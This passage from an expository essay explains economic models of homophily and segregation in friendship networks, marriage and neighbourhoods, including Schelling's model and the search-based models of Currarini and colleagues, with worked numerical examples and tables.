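In this formula, M is the number of possible traits, not the highest total payoff. μ is the mutation rate of p multiplied by the population size, and ν is the same for the trait. With four traits and μ = ν = 3, K is 72/72 = 1, so homophily evolves only if similar partners are worth more. With two traits, K is 24/48 = 0.5, and homophily evolves even if different partners are worth almost twice as much. If trait mutations are very rare, K is close to zero and nearly any positive a is enough for homophily to evolve, because one trait usually takes over the population and individuals who look for partners with a different trait rarely find them. A meeting bias makes homophily even more likely to evolve.

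The rule differs from both a bonus and strong homophily. An individual with *p* = 0.7 seeks outsiders 30% of the time however much they are worth, while someone with a bonus would consider what they offer. Only *p* = 1 looks like strong homophily, since such an individual never accepts an outsider, whatever the outsider offers. The benefit also has a different source. Fu and colleagues assume that interacting with a similar partner gives a benefit *a*, for instance because similar individuals communicate more easily. In Wang and Wu's model, a similar partner is no more productive than anyone else who would behave in the same way.

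Fu and colleagues also estimate p from records of who associates with whom, at between 0.53 and 0.68 for humans, dolphins, zebras and colobus monkeys. They assume that the observed contacts result from individuals' choices of partner, so a bias in who meets whom could produce some of the same values.

### Would the results survive in a less convenient world?

Both forms of homophily do best when combined with a preference for efficiency, but it is unclear how many people have that preference. Wang and Wu call the experimental evidence inconclusive. But they point out that most experiments assign partners, so they can't detect people who value efficiency only with partners of their own type. They suggest letting participants choose each other and then comparing how they treat partners and non-partners.

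The model also assumes that people lose no utility by changing partners. Suppose they lost 1 unit. A weakly homophilous, efficient northerner who left an equally efficient southerner for a similar northerner would gain only the bonus, so a bonus of 0.5 would no longer separate the original pair, even with visible types. A strongly homophilous northerner would gain the whole value of the new match and would still leave. Such losses would make weak homophily less reliable.

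Having to search for partners could also hurt the strong form, since searching takes time that people could spend earning. If strongly homophilous people are 1% of the population and meet others at random, they need 100 meetings on average to find one of their own. In Wang and Wu's model they find each other at once, which is why the preference does well at every population share. If they had to search, the preference might do well once it was common but have great difficulty becoming common.

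The assumption I would expect to matter most for ethnicity or caste is that people care about their partner's preference. 

In the model, "northerner" means someone with a particular preference. A northerner can therefore safely accept the worse role with another northerner, because the gain goes to someone with the same preference and helps it spread. Wang and Wu note that people might really care about a characteristic that always goes together with the preference, but they leave out the case in which someone has one without the other.

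Suppose strongly homophilous, efficient northerners care about a northern accent, and some people with the accent always insist on leading. In the lead-or-follow game, a northerner who follows such a person earns 1 and the leader earns 3. The northerner does not want to leave, because the partner has the accent and the total of 4 is as high as possible. The leaders earn more, so they spread, and strong homophily does not prevent this.

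## How do models of network formation represent homophily?

In the models so far, each agent has one partner. In a friendship network, people can have many friends and can also benefit from their friends' friends, who may know of a job or a flat. Type can therefore affect how much effort a friendship takes, how valuable a direct friend is, or how valuable people further away are. Most network models use one of the first two options. Nearly all of these amount to weak homophily, but the size of the bonus for similarity often depends on who else a person knows.

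### Cheaper links to similar people

Many economists start from the connections model, which Jackson and Wolinsky (1996) introduced in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*. People in this model benefit from everyone they can reach through the network, but less from those further away. A friend is worth δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. A friend of a friend is worth δ², someone three steps away is worth δ³, and so on. With δ = 0.5, these values are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. People pay only for their direct links.

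Every link costs the same in the original model. Jackson and Rogers (2004), in *The Economics of Small Worlds*, instead put people on islands and made links within an island cheaper. An island can be a real place, but it can also stand for a political camp or a field of research. Each person in a link pays c if the other is from the same island and C if not, where C is greater than c. Person i's utility is

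uᵢ = Σ δ^d(i,j) − Σ cᵢⱼ

The first sum covers everyone i can reach, and d(i,j) is the number of steps from i to j. The second sum covers only i's direct links, and cᵢⱼ is either c or C.

The lower cost is a bonus under another name. A direct friend is worth δ minus the cost of the link, which is the same as

(δ − C) + (C − c) · 1{same type}

This is the weak homophily formula with v = δ − C and b = C − c. For example, if δ is 0.5, c is 0.2 and C is 0.6, a similar friend is worth 0.3 and an outsider is worth −0.1, so the bonus is 0.4. Nobody could tell from a person's choice of friends whether that person finds outsiders tiring or enjoys similar people more.

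In *The Impact of Incomplete Information on Network Formation with Heterogeneous Agents*, Zhang and Carver (2021) observe that models of segregation usually give same-type links either a greater benefit or a lower cost. The two are equivalent only if the extra benefit comes from direct friends. If similar people bring a greater benefit at every distance, including as friends of friends, no change in the cost of links can reproduce this, because only direct links have a cost. They also cite Galeotti, Goyal and Kamphorst's earlier finding that differences in costs shape the general structure of a network, while differences in benefits have much less influence on it.

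### Bridges between two groups

Suppose there are three northerners and three southerners, δ is 0.5, and links within a group cost less than 0.25. Everyone then links to everyone else in their own group. Without a direct link, two northerners would be worth at most 0.25 to each other, as friends of friends. A direct link raises this to 0.5, so each gains at least 0.25, which is more than the link costs.

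A bridge is a link between people of different types. The northerner who builds the first bridge gets 0.5 from the southerner at the other end and 0.25 from each of that southerner's two friends, for a total of 1. The southerner gets the same from the northerners. So both want the bridge if C is below 1.

A second bridge adds less value than the first. Once the first exists, a northerner without a bridge can already reach one southerner in two steps and the other two in three, which is worth 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.5. Having their own bridge would raise this to 1, a gain of 0.5. So if C is between 0.5 and 1, every pairwise stable network has exactly one bridge. Similar calculations give the rest of the table.

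| Cost of a cross-type link (C) | Bridges in every stable network |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 9 (everyone knows everyone) |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | 3 (one for each person) |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 |
| Above 1 | 0 |

If C is 0.9, the northerner loses 0.4 on the friendship with the southerner at the other end of the bridge, but accepts this loss for the sake of the southerner's friends. The larger the other group, the larger the loss a northerner will accept. With 100 people in each group, the first bridge would be worth 0.5 + 99 × 0.25 = 25.25 to each of its two builders. A bonus that separates two groups of three may therefore be far too small to separate two groups of 100, and no single bonus separates groups of every size.

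Jackson and Rogers use this reasoning to explain "small worlds", networks in which people's friends mostly know each other and yet everyone is only a few steps from everyone else. Similar people form tight groups because links between them take little effort. A few links between different people are still worth the greater effort because they give access to so many other people.

People may still build too few bridges, because only the two who build a bridge give up utility for it, while their friends benefit too. In the example, the first bridge gives the three northerners a total of 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.125 = 2, and the southerners the same. The two builders give up 2C between them, so the bridge raises the total utility of the six people if C is below 2, but nobody will build it if C is above 1.

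### Costs that depend on a person's other friends

Someone who already has friends in another group may find it easier to make more. De Martí and Zenou (2013), in *Segregation in Friendship Networks*, add this idea to the connections model. A link between two people of the same type always costs c. A link between people of different types costs

c + k · eᵢ · eⱼ

where k is a positive number and e is the share of same-type people among a person's other friends. If both people otherwise have only same-type friends, each pays c + k. If one of them has two similar friends and one outsider besides the new friend, that person's e is 2/3 and the cost falls to c + (2/3)k. If either of them has no similar friends, the link costs only c. This is weak homophily with a bonus of k · eᵢ · eⱼ, which people can shrink by mixing.

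The same people can therefore settle into very different networks. Take the three northerners and three southerners again, with c = 0.05 and k = 0.7. One stable network has a single bridge, which gives each builder a benefit of 1 at a cost of 0.75. Any second bridge would involve someone who does not have one yet, and that person would gain 0.5 at a cost of at least 0.05 + (2/3) × 0.7 ≈ 0.52.

The network that links everybody to everybody is also stable. Each person has two similar friends and three outsiders. Leaving out the link in question, half of each person's other friends are similar, so a cross-type link costs 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225. Nobody wants to drop an outsider, because they would lose 0.25, which is more than the link costs. Dropping a similar friend would also lose them 0.25. It would save 0.05 on that link and a total of 0.175 on the links to the three outsiders, but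 the combined saving of 0.225 is still less than the loss.

Everyone in this example is better off in the mixed network, with a utility of about 1.73, while nobody has more than 1.40 with the single bridge. But De Martí and Zenou find that in other cases segregation can give higher total utility than integration, because people in a mixed network have many high-cost links. They conclude that policies to reduce segregation are worthwhile only if they lower the cost of cross-type links enough.

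Their model also has a stable network with complete heterophily, in which everyone's friends are all outsiders, although a link to an outsider never costs less than a link to a similar person. If δ is 0.5, this requires c to be between 0.25 and 0.375. Nobody has a similar friend, so e is 0 for everyone and both kinds of link cost the same. A person can already reach everyone of their own type in two steps, so a direct link to one of them would add a benefit of only 0.25. Dropping an outsider would put that outsider three steps away, a loss of 0.375.

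*Network Creation with Homophilic Agents* (Bullinger, Lenzner and Melnichenko, 2022) compares two other rules of this kind. People in its model want to be close to everyone, and each step of distance to another person lowers their payoff by 1. Each link also lowers it by a base amount, P, plus an amount that depends on the types of the person's neighbours.

Under the first rule, similar friends make every link cheaper. Someone with f similar friends pays P · (1 + 1/(f + 1)) for each link, including links to outsiders. For example, a person with two similar friends and two outsiders pays 4 × 1.33P = 5.33P. A third outsider would bring this to 5 × 1.33P = 6.67P, while a third similar friend would bring it to only 5 × 1.25P = 6.25P. The bonus for choosing the similar friend is the difference, about 0.42P. If m is the number of friends that a person already has, the bonus is

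P · (m + 1) / [(f + 1)(f + 2)]

It is largest for people who have many friends but few similar ones. Someone with nine friends, all outsiders, pays 2P per link, or 18P in total. Adding a first similar friend would lower the price to 1.5P per link, so all ten links would cost 15P, which is less than the original nine.

Under the second rule, the cost of a similar friend is always P, while the cost of an outsider falls with each one a person befriends, from 2P for the first to 1.5P for the second and 1.33P for the third. The bonus for a similar friend is therefore P when a person knows no outsiders and P/10 when they know nine. This follows the "contact hypothesis" in social psychology, which holds that contact between groups weakens prejudice.

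Suppose the first rule applies to a group of three and a group of five. A direct link to someone two steps away shortens the distance by 1, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than 1. For a member of the small group with two similar friends, a link to an outsider costs 1.33P, which is worthwhile if P is below 0.75. For a member of the large group with four similar friends, it costs 1.2P, which is worthwhile if P is below 0.83. Members of the small group are more reluctant to link to outsiders because they have fewer similar friends to lower the cost. If P is below 0.75, the only stable network links everyone to everyone, with 15 bridges. If P is between 0.83 and 1, every stable network has just three bridges, which connect each member of the small group to a different member of the large one. Bullinger and colleagues found almost the same stable networks under both rules.

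### Costs that people have to guess

In the models above, people know each other's types. Zhang and Carver assume instead that the cost of a link depends on a hidden type, such as temperament, which people discover only after they link. Until then, they see only the other person's social group, such as ethnicity, and have to guess the hidden type.

Suppose a link costs 0.1 if two people's hidden types match and 0.6 if they don't, and that δ is 0.5. Two people who already have a friend in common would each gain δ − δ² = 0.25 from a direct link, if it brought them no closer to anyone else. Each will agree to it only if they think there is at least a 70% chance of a match, because 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25. If people put the chance at 80% within their own ethnic group and 50% outside it, they will accept such a friend of a friend from their own group but not from another, although their utility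 function doesn't include ethnicity. They will still befriend an outsider they have no connection to, because that link is worth at least 0.5 and its expected cost is only 0.35. This is weak homophily towards the hidden type, and people treat ethnic groups differently because of a belief rather than a preference about ethnicity. If the belief is wrong, they may be slow to find out, because they turn down many of the people who would prove it wrong.

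### Counting friends of each type

Currarini and colleagues leave out friends of friends altogether. Utility in their model depends only on how many same-type friends (s) and different-type friends (d) a person has. Their main example is

U(s, d) = (s + γd)^a

where γ is the cross-type discount and the exponent a is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, two outsiders count as much as one similar friend. A γ between 0 and 1 gives neither a fixed bonus nor strong homophily.

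Because of the exponent, each additional friend adds less utility than the one before, and the gap between what a similar friend and an outsider would add also shrinks. Suppose a is 0.5, so that utility is a square root, and γ is 0.5. A person without friends gains 1 from a similar friend and √0.5 ≈ 0.71 from an outsider, a gap of 0.29. A person with nine similar friends gains √10 − √9 ≈ 0.16 from another similar friend and √9.5 − √9 ≈ 0.08 from an outsider, a gap of 0.08.

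People make friends by searching. Everyone enters a pool, such as the students who are new to a school, and meets one person per unit of time, at a cost of c. They befriend everyone they meet, since every friend adds some utility, so all they have to decide is when to stop. The share of similar people among those they meet, q, equals their type's share of the pool, which depends on how long each type keeps searching. When a is 0.5, the best number of friends is

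t = [γ + (1 − γ)q] / (4c²)

If γ is below 1, this number rises with q, because a person who meets more people of their own type benefits more from each meeting. The table shows the equilibrium when two thirds of the newcomers are one type, one third are the other, and c is 0.15.

| γ | Larger group's share of the pool | Friends per person, larger group | Friends per person, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
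| 1 | 67% | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 9.6 | 7.0 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 10.2 | 2.0 |

Currarini and colleagues wanted to explain why, in American high schools, members of small minorities had about six friends on average, while members of groups that made up nearly the whole school had more than eight. They prove that everyone makes the same number of friends if type doesn't matter, but that if people prefer similar friends, members of the larger of two groups make more friends each. Members of the larger group meet more similar people, so they search for longer. This increases their share of the people searching, which gives them a reason to search for longer still and the smaller group a reason to stop earlier.

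In this example, as γ approaches 0 and homophily becomes strong, the smaller group's number of friends also approaches 0, even though there are plenty of similar people its members would like to meet. They give up searching because too many of their meetings are with people who are worth nothing to them. This outcome depends on the exponent a. If a is below 0.5, the value of additional friends falls faster, and some members of the smaller group remain in the pool and can still be met.

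The smaller group also looks as if it preferred outsiders. At γ = 0.5, only 27% of its members' friends are of their own type, less than the group's 33% share of the newcomers, although both groups have the same preference. The two groups' shares of the pool must add up to 100%, so when one group exceeds its share of the newcomers, the other falls short. To let both groups exceed it, Currarini and colleagues add a meeting bias:

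q₁^β + q₂^β = 1

Here q₁ and q₂ are the shares of meetings that members of groups 1 and 2 have with their own type. Meetings are random if β is 1. If β is 2 and the groups are equally large, 71% of each person's meetings are with their own type. The model represents preference with γ and opportunity with β, and fitting the data from schools requires both.

People in this model accept everyone they meet as a friend. In *Supplementary Material to "An Economic Model of Friendship"*, Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2007) consider what happens if people want only a limited number of friends, which can make them choosy. In the simplest case, everyone wants just one. Suppose a similar friend adds 1.5 to a person's payoff, a dissimilar friend adds 1, and each meeting subtracts 0.2. Someone who waits for a similar friend needs 1/q meetings on average, where q is the share of people they meet who are similar.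 If q is 70%, these meetings subtract 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29, which is less than the extra 0.5 from a similar friend, so the person refuses dissimilar people. If q is 30%, the meetings subtract 0.67, so the person accepts anyone.

The majority therefore refuses the minority, so the minority has to make friends within its own group, although it would have accepted outsiders. Currarini and colleagues also show that when people can refuse friends, every group can have more same-type friends than its population share implies, even if meetings are random.

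### Homophily next to other motives

People also choose friends for reasons other than type, and some models add these motives together. In *Friends with Costs and Benefits*, Balepur, Lee and Sundaram (2023) assume that each person can have only a limited number of friends. If the limit is four, a homophilous person gets 1/4 from each similar friend and nothing from an outsider, which looks like strong homophily. But a homophilous person who also likes close-knit groups gets another 1/6 for each pair of their friends who know each other, whatever their types. An outsider who already knows two of this person's friends therefore adds 2/6 ≈ 0.33, more than the 0.25 from a similar person who knows none of them. Together, the two parts give weak homophily with a bonus of 0.25.

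Econometricians usually write homophily as a matter of degree. In *Homophily and transitivity in dynamic network formation*, Dano, Graham and Sbai Sassi (2026) assume that two people are more likely to link if they were friends before, if they have friends in common, and if they are close to each other in their characteristics. The effects are additive, and one can write the part that doesn't change over time as

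Aᵢⱼ = λᵢ + λⱼ − (distance between i and j)

where λ measures how good a friend a person is to anyone. *Heterogeneous Peer Effects with Endogenous Network Formation* (2026) similarly uses the absolute difference between two people's characteristics. This is again weak homophily, but the bonus fades gradually as people become less alike. Enough common friends can make up for any difference. If each common friend adds 0.5, for example, four of them cancel out a distance of 2.

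In *The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation*, Betancourt (2025) makes utility depend on how many neighbours of each type a person has and on patterns of links, such as links that go both ways. People meet at random, and random shocks also affect their choices. In a very large population, the probability that any two people form a link then depends only on their types.

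In the simplest case, patterns have no value and each neighbour is worth a fixed amount x. The probability is then

1 / (1 + e^(−λx))

where λ now measures how much incentives matter compared with the random shocks. Suppose λ is 1, similar people are worth 2, and outsiders are worth 0. People then form 88% of the possible links to their own type, but also 50% of the possible links to outsiders, because they are indifferent and the shocks decide. If every link also costs 3, the probabilities are 27% and 5%. Strong homophily by itself gives people no reason to avoid outsiders, so the cost of a link has to supply one.

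A gradual preference for nearby partners can also produce a sharp boundary in who links with whom. In one of Betancourt's examples, firms are spread around a circle, and a firm that wants to trade with another pays a cost that rises steadily with distance. It earns v if the other firm wants to trade too. If the shocks are small enough, firms trade with nearly everyone up to the distance at which v is twice the cost, and with almost nobody beyond it. An offer to trade is worth making only if the other firm is likely to reciprocate, so a slight fall in one firm's interest also reduces the other's.

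### Can strongly homophilous people have outsiders as friends?

When each agent can have only one partner, an agent with strong homophily prefers any acceptable similar partner to any outsider. In a network, the same agent may have reason to link to an outsider who is connected to similar people.

Suppose four northerners are each linked to the same southerner but not to each other. The northerners are strongly homophilous, meaning they get utility only from other northerners, whether directly or through somebody else. The southerner has no bias. As before, δ is 0.5. Links between northerners cost 0.3, and links between a northerner and the southerner cost 0.45.

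This star is pairwise stable:

- Each northerner gets nothing from the southerner but reaches three northerners in two steps, which is worth 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The link costs 0.45, so cutting it would lower the northerner's utility from 0.30 to 0.
- The southerner gets 0.5 from each northerner and pays 0.45, so each link is worth keeping.
- Two northerners who formed a direct link would each gain 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, but the link would cost each of them 0.3.

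The four northerners' only friend is a southerner, so someone who saw only the network would think they avoided each other. They keep this link because it connects them to the other northerners at low cost. If links between northerners cost less than 0.25, they would link directly to each other and then drop the southerner.

All four northerners would be better off than in the star around the southerner if three of them instead had links to the fourth. The fourth would have a utility of 3 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the other three would each have 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 − 0.3 = 0.7. This network is also stable, but they can't get there from the southerner's star by changing one link at a time, because the first direct link between two northerners would leave both worse off.

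The star around the southerner also couldn't grow from nothing in this way. The first northerner to befriend the southerner would lose 0.45 and reach nobody of interest. The five must have come together some other way, such as through a shared employer or before the northerners cared about type.

The result also depends on what strong homophily applies to, and there are at least three possibilities. It may apply only to direct friends, so an outsider is worth nothing as a friend but people further away keep their full value. It may apply to everyone a person reaches, as in the star, so outsiders are worth nothing at any distance. Or it may apply to whole paths, so even a similar person is worth nothing if the connection runs through an outsider. The table compares these with weak homophily in the groups of three and the star. The middle column assumes that everyone in the two groups has the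 preference.

| Preference | Will two groups of three build a bridge? | Is the star around the southerner stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (cheaper same-type links) | Yes, if C is below 1 | Yes |
| Strong, for direct friends | Yes, if C is below 0.5 | Yes |
| Strong, for everyone reached | No | Yes |
| Strong, for whole paths | No | No |

If strong homophily applies only to direct friends, a northerner who builds a bridge to a southerner gets nothing from that southerner but still gets 0.25 from each of the southerner's two friends. Oddly, a southerner two steps away is worth 0.25 to the northerner but becomes worth nothing once they are friends. This would make sense if the northerner found southerners' company tedious but valued the job offers they passed on through others.

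If strong homophily applies to everyone reached, the same bridge is worthless because it leads only to southerners. This version suits someone who wants to speak their own language but doesn't mind who introduces them to other speakers. Strong homophily for whole paths suits someone who would not trust an introduction from an outsider. It is the only one of the three versions under which no northerner ever pays for a link to a southerner.

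## How much segregation can a weak preference produce?

Suppose two equally large groups meet at random, and everyone befriends 55% of the people they meet from their own group and 50% of those from the other. Then 55 of every 105 friendships, or about 52%, are within a group, compared with 50% if nobody had a preference. The effect is small because no one's choice changes the options anyone else faces. Other models can produce complete separation from a weak preference, or quite mixed groups from a strong one.

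### Schelling's neighbourhoods

The best-known example is the economist Thomas Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), which places 35 people of each of two types in random order along a line. Everyone wants at least half of their eight nearest neighbours, four on each side, to be of their own type. Going from left to right, each dissatisfied person moves to the nearest point that meets this demand, squeezing in between two others. Nobody tries to predict what the others will do.

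In a smaller version, ten people sit in a circle, and each wants at least two of their four nearest neighbours to be similar. If northerners (N) and southerners (S) alternate, everyone is content, because each person has two similar neighbours, one two seats away on each side. Then two adjacent people swap seats. The table shows the seating order from then on, with the last person sitting beside the first. If two places are equally near, people move to the one on the right.

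| Step | Seating order |
|---|---|
| After the swap | N S N S S N N S N S |
| The third person moves right, past two southerners | N S S S N N N S N S |
| The eighth person moves right, past a northerner and a southerner | N S S S N N N N S S |
| The first person moves left, past two southerners | S S S N N N N N S S |

After the swap, the third, fifth, sixth and eighth people are dissatisfied, with only one similar neighbour each. The third person's move satisfies the fifth and sixth, so they stay. But after the eighth person also moves, the first person, who was content at the start, has four southern neighbours and leaves too. All the northerners now sit together and everyone is content. The average share of similar neighbours has risen from 40% to 70%, although nobody wanted more than 50%.

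In Schelling's line of 70, 26 people were dissatisfied at first. After two rounds of moves everyone was content, and the line consisted of six blocks averaging 12 people each. On average, 81.5% of a person's neighbours were of the same type, and 30 people had no neighbours of the other type. Everyone would also have been content if the two types had alternated regularly along the line.

Schelling got similar results on a board of 208 squares with 138 people, where each person's neighbours were those on the eight surrounding squares. Before anyone moved, one type had 53% similar neighbours on average and the other had 46%. Afterwards, the shares were about 83% and 80%.

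These people have a version of weak homophily in which they get the whole bonus if at least half of their neighbours are similar to them, and nothing extra for more. Because moving is free, a bonus of one cent leads to the same moves as a bonus of a thousand euros. If moving cost two cents, people with the one-cent bonus would all stay where they were.

The threshold matters much more. Schelling also considers neighbourhoods with fixed boundaries, where people either stay or leave. If both types accept being a minority of 25% or more, any mixture between 25% and 75% can last. But if one type starts at 20%, its members leave and only the other type remains. Complete segregation then persists because nobody wants to be the first to move into an area occupied entirely by the other type.

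Small minorities become especially concentrated in the line model. If a type makes up only 10% of the population, four of its members live close together in only a few places, so people from far away gather there. Schelling estimates that the average block of such a minority would contain more than 100 people. Limiting how far people can move helps the minority. If those who can't reach a satisfactory place settle for three similar neighbours out of eight, others soon join them, and everyone gets the neighbourhood they wanted with less travel.

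### What if everyone prefers a mixed neighbourhood?

Schelling's people are just as happy among their own type as in a mixed neighbourhood. In *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2007, Pancs and Vriend (2003) used simulations to test whether people would segregate less if they preferred mixing. In each run, they put ten people of each type on a board of 25 squares, then 100,000 times picked a person at random and let them move to the best free square. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs. A cluster is a connected block of similar people, so two clusters mean complete segregation.

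| Preference | Similar neighbours | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| None (random placement) | 47% | 7.8 |
| Schelling's: at least half similar | 80% | 2.1 |
| Half and half is best, being in the minority is worst | 73% | 2.0 |
| Half and half is best, majority and minority are equally bad | 50% | 5.0 |

With the preference in the third row, 98% of the runs ended in complete segregation, compared with 91% under Schelling's preference. For example, someone might value a half-and-half neighbourhood at 60, an entirely similar one at 10, and any neighbourhood where similar people are in the minority at 0. If this person has four similar neighbours and four different ones, and someone from the other group replaces one of the similar neighbours, the value falls from 60 to 0. The person will then move to an entirely similar neighbourhood if nothing better is free. That move makes the old neighbourhood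 less mixed, so someone else may want to leave it. The neighbourhoods around the free squares also become less mixed, which leaves people who want a mixed neighbourhood with nowhere to go.

The preference in the fourth row removes the special aversion to being in the minority, and most of the segregation disappears. The difference is even clearer on a board of 10,000 squares, where a population that started with about 2,000 clusters ended up with about 12 under the third preference and 1,700 under the fourth. Segregation arises on the board because people would rather be in a large majority than a small minority, even if both are far from what they want most.

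However, Pancs and Vriend prove that on a line that closes into a ring, complete segregation is the only long-run outcome even with the fourth preference. The final seating order at the round table illustrates this. The northerner in the middle has four similar neighbours and would prefer two, so they move to the border between the groups. This pushes the northerner already at the border one place inwards, where three of their four neighbours are similar. People keep moving to the border, and the groups stay as separate as before. Even perfect alternation doesn't last in this version, because people also move between places they like equally.

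Teaching people to value mixed neighbourhoods may therefore do harm. Under Schelling's preference, everyone in a segregated city is content. If people came to prefer mixing but still disliked being in the minority, the city would remain about as segregated, and most of them would be unhappy with it. Similarly, in Zhang's mathematical model in *Residential segregation in an all-integrationist world* (2004), segregation emerges and persists although everyone prefers a neighbourhood that is half black and half white.

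Other motives can weaken the effect. In *Segregation and the Provision of Spatially Defined Local Public Goods* (2018), people also want to live near a public good, such as a park, and segregation falls somewhat but persists. Cerqueti, De Benedictis and Leone Sciabolazza (2021) added friendships to Schelling's model and found that friendships can reinforce the initial configuration if people have many friends and live very close to them. Presumably this can preserve a mixed city as well as a segregated one.

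The model shows that mild preferences could produce segregation, not that they did. Schelling left out organised discrimination and differences in income, and accepted that both might matter more than individual choice. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a set of online research notes, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" how racial segregation arose in America.

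### Searching only within one's own group

Groups can also separate because looking for outsiders takes a little effort, even if nobody cares about type. The earlier model by Currarini, Jackson and Pin could fit American school friendships only by assuming a meeting bias. *A Simple Model of Homophily in Social Networks* (Currarini, Matheson and Vega-Redondo, 2016) explains where such a bias could come from.

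In their model, people value only the number of different partners they find. Everyone has the same number of random meetings, and some of the people they meet are suitable. Searching within their own group is free, but searching the whole population has a fixed cost c, which might be the effort of learning a language or travelling across town. The drawback of searching only within a small group is meeting the same people repeatedly.

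Suppose each person has ten meetings. In a group of size g, a single meeting misses any particular member with probability 1 − 1/g, so all ten miss that member with probability (1 − 1/g)¹⁰. The expected number of different people met is therefore

g · [1 − (1 − 1/g)¹⁰]

A person can expect to meet 6.5 different people in a group of 10, 8.0 in a group of 20, 9.6 in a group of 100 and almost 10 in a very large population. If each new person is worth 1 on average, searching everywhere yields 10 − c, where c is the cost of doing so. When c is 1, people search only within their group if they can expect to meet at least 9 different people there, which requires a group of at least 43.

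A simple approximation shows how this threshold depends on the cost. Ten meetings make 45 pairs of meetings, and each pair involves the same person twice with probability 1/g. A group member therefore loses about 45/g to repeated meetings, and searches outside only if this loss is greater than c. The threshold is about

g = 45/c

A cost of 0.1 is only 1% of what the ten meetings are worth. Yet in groups with more than about 450 members, it stops everyone from looking for outsiders, because outsiders offer almost nothing that the group lacks. Homophily in this model jumps from none to complete at that size, whatever the group's share of the population.

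Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a school and the cost is again 1. In a school of 300, the minority's 30 members would each meet 8.6 different people by searching among themselves and 9.9 by searching the whole school, which is worth 8.9 after the cost. They search the whole school, and only about 10% of their friends are similar. In a school of 1,000, the minority's 100 members do better by searching among themselves (9.6 compared with 9.0 after the cost), so all their friends are similar. This fits an earlier finding that American schools with more than 1,000 students have higher homophily indices than smaller schools.

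Marriage is different because two people from different groups can meet only if both are looking outside their own group. If nobody else is looking, no one has a reason to make even the smallest effort to do so. Complete separation is therefore always an equilibrium, although everyone might be better off if several small groups began to search more widely.

### Do friendships and marriages fit the search model?

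Currarini, Matheson and Vega-Redondo tested these predictions on the friendships of 55,676 students in 78 American schools and on about 501,000 marriages in 212 cities. Among groups with the same share of the population, they checked whether people in larger groups were more likely to have only same-race friends or a same-race spouse. Group size had the predicted effect on the friendships of black, Hispanic and Asian students and on the marriages of white, Hispanic, Asian and Native American women. It had no clear effect on the friendships of white students or the marriages of black women.

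The effect also weakens as a group's share grows. By their estimates, it would reverse for black students once they make up more than about 57% of their school. The authors suggest that most people in such groups already search only within the group, so few are left to switch. Large groups may also have their own churches, clubs and shops, which would produce the same pattern without anyone deciding where to search.

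A second test concerned students who had at least one friend of another race. If homophily comes only from where people search, most of these students should search the whole school and befriend students of other races in proportion to their share of the school. White and Hispanic students roughly did. But among black and Asian students, the share of friendships with students of other races was on average about 19 percentage points below those students' share of the school.

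Even the result for white and Hispanic students is weaker evidence than it looks, because including only students with at least one outside friend raises the average share of outside friends. Suppose students choose five friends at random in a school where 20% of the others are outsiders. Among those with at least one outside friend, outsiders make up about 30% of friends. A group that averages 20% in this test, the same as the school's share, may therefore still be avoiding outsiders.

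The marriage data support a more distinctive prediction, that if only small groups search widely, their members should meet and marry each other unusually often. Women from groups with at most 50 members in their city married into other small groups about 5 percentage points more often than random matching would imply. Friendships showed no such excess, but students could name someone as a friend without that person's agreement. The model predicts this difference, which a simple preference for one's own race wouldn't obviously explain.

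### Inherited rules for making friends

People may also follow rules that made sense for their ancestors. *Evolutionarily stable networks* (Bayer, 2023), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, finds that extreme homophily can persist even when hardly anyone wants it.

The population consists of two clans. Any two people can form a link, which costs each of them c and gives each a benefit w that varies from pair to pair. Most people are "moderates", who don't care about clans. A few are "radicals", who lose φ (phi) for every link between the clans, including links between other people.

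If everyone pursues their own interest, the radicals can refuse only their own links. Two moderates from different clans link whenever w is greater than c, as two moderates from the same clan would. Homophily approaches zero as the radicals' share of the population approaches zero.

Bayer compares this with a population in which people inherit their rules for linking. Relatives tend to live in the same group, so members of a person's group share that person's rule more often than they would by chance. This excess probability, r, is Alger and Weibull's index of assortativity. People don't inherit their clan or their radicalism, so someone with a given rule may be a moderate who forms the link or a radical who suffers from it.

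Consider a rule that tells two moderates from different clans to link. A carrier who is one of the two has a partner with the same rule with probability r, and then gains w − c. For a carrier who is a radical bystander, both of the others have the rule with probability r², and the carrier then loses φ. If there are R radicals, the rule spreads if

2r(w − c) > r²φR

which is the same as

w > c + rφR/2

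Moderates therefore act as if they cared about the radicals' feelings, and the number of radicals matters instead of their share. Suppose c is 1, φ is 0.5, r is 0.1, and w is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 4. Within a clan, 75% of possible links form. In a village of 100 people with 10 radicals, moderates form a link with the other clan if w is above 1.25, so 69% of the possible links between clans form. In a town of 10,000 with 100 radicals, w has to be above 3.5, and only 12.5% form. The clans are far more separate in the town, even though radicals make up 1% of its population, compared with 10% of the village's.

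Bayer proves that homophily approaches its maximum if the population and the number of radicals grow without limit while the radicals' share goes to zero. The average dislike of mixing then disappears, but the total dislike doesn't, because every additional radical objects to every link between the clans. If radicals cared instead about the proportion of links that cross clans, a single link would hardly matter to them in a large town, and the effect would vanish.

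The result also requires r to stay constant as the group grows. Bayer justifies this by assuming that populations have grown too quickly for inherited behaviour to adapt, and admits that the assumption is strong. A town of 10,000 strangers is very different from a village of relatives, so the model is better for explaining how old habits could persist after their causes have gone than for making predictions about modern cities.

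### When similar partners run out

Strong preferences can also produce little sorting. In *Making Friends* (Jiménez-Martínez and Melguizo-López, 2022), each person has a limited amount of effort to spend on friends and can put at most 1 unit into each friendship. The quality of a friendship is the average of the two people's efforts. People have more effort than they can spend within their own group, but not enough to put a full unit into a friendship with everyone.

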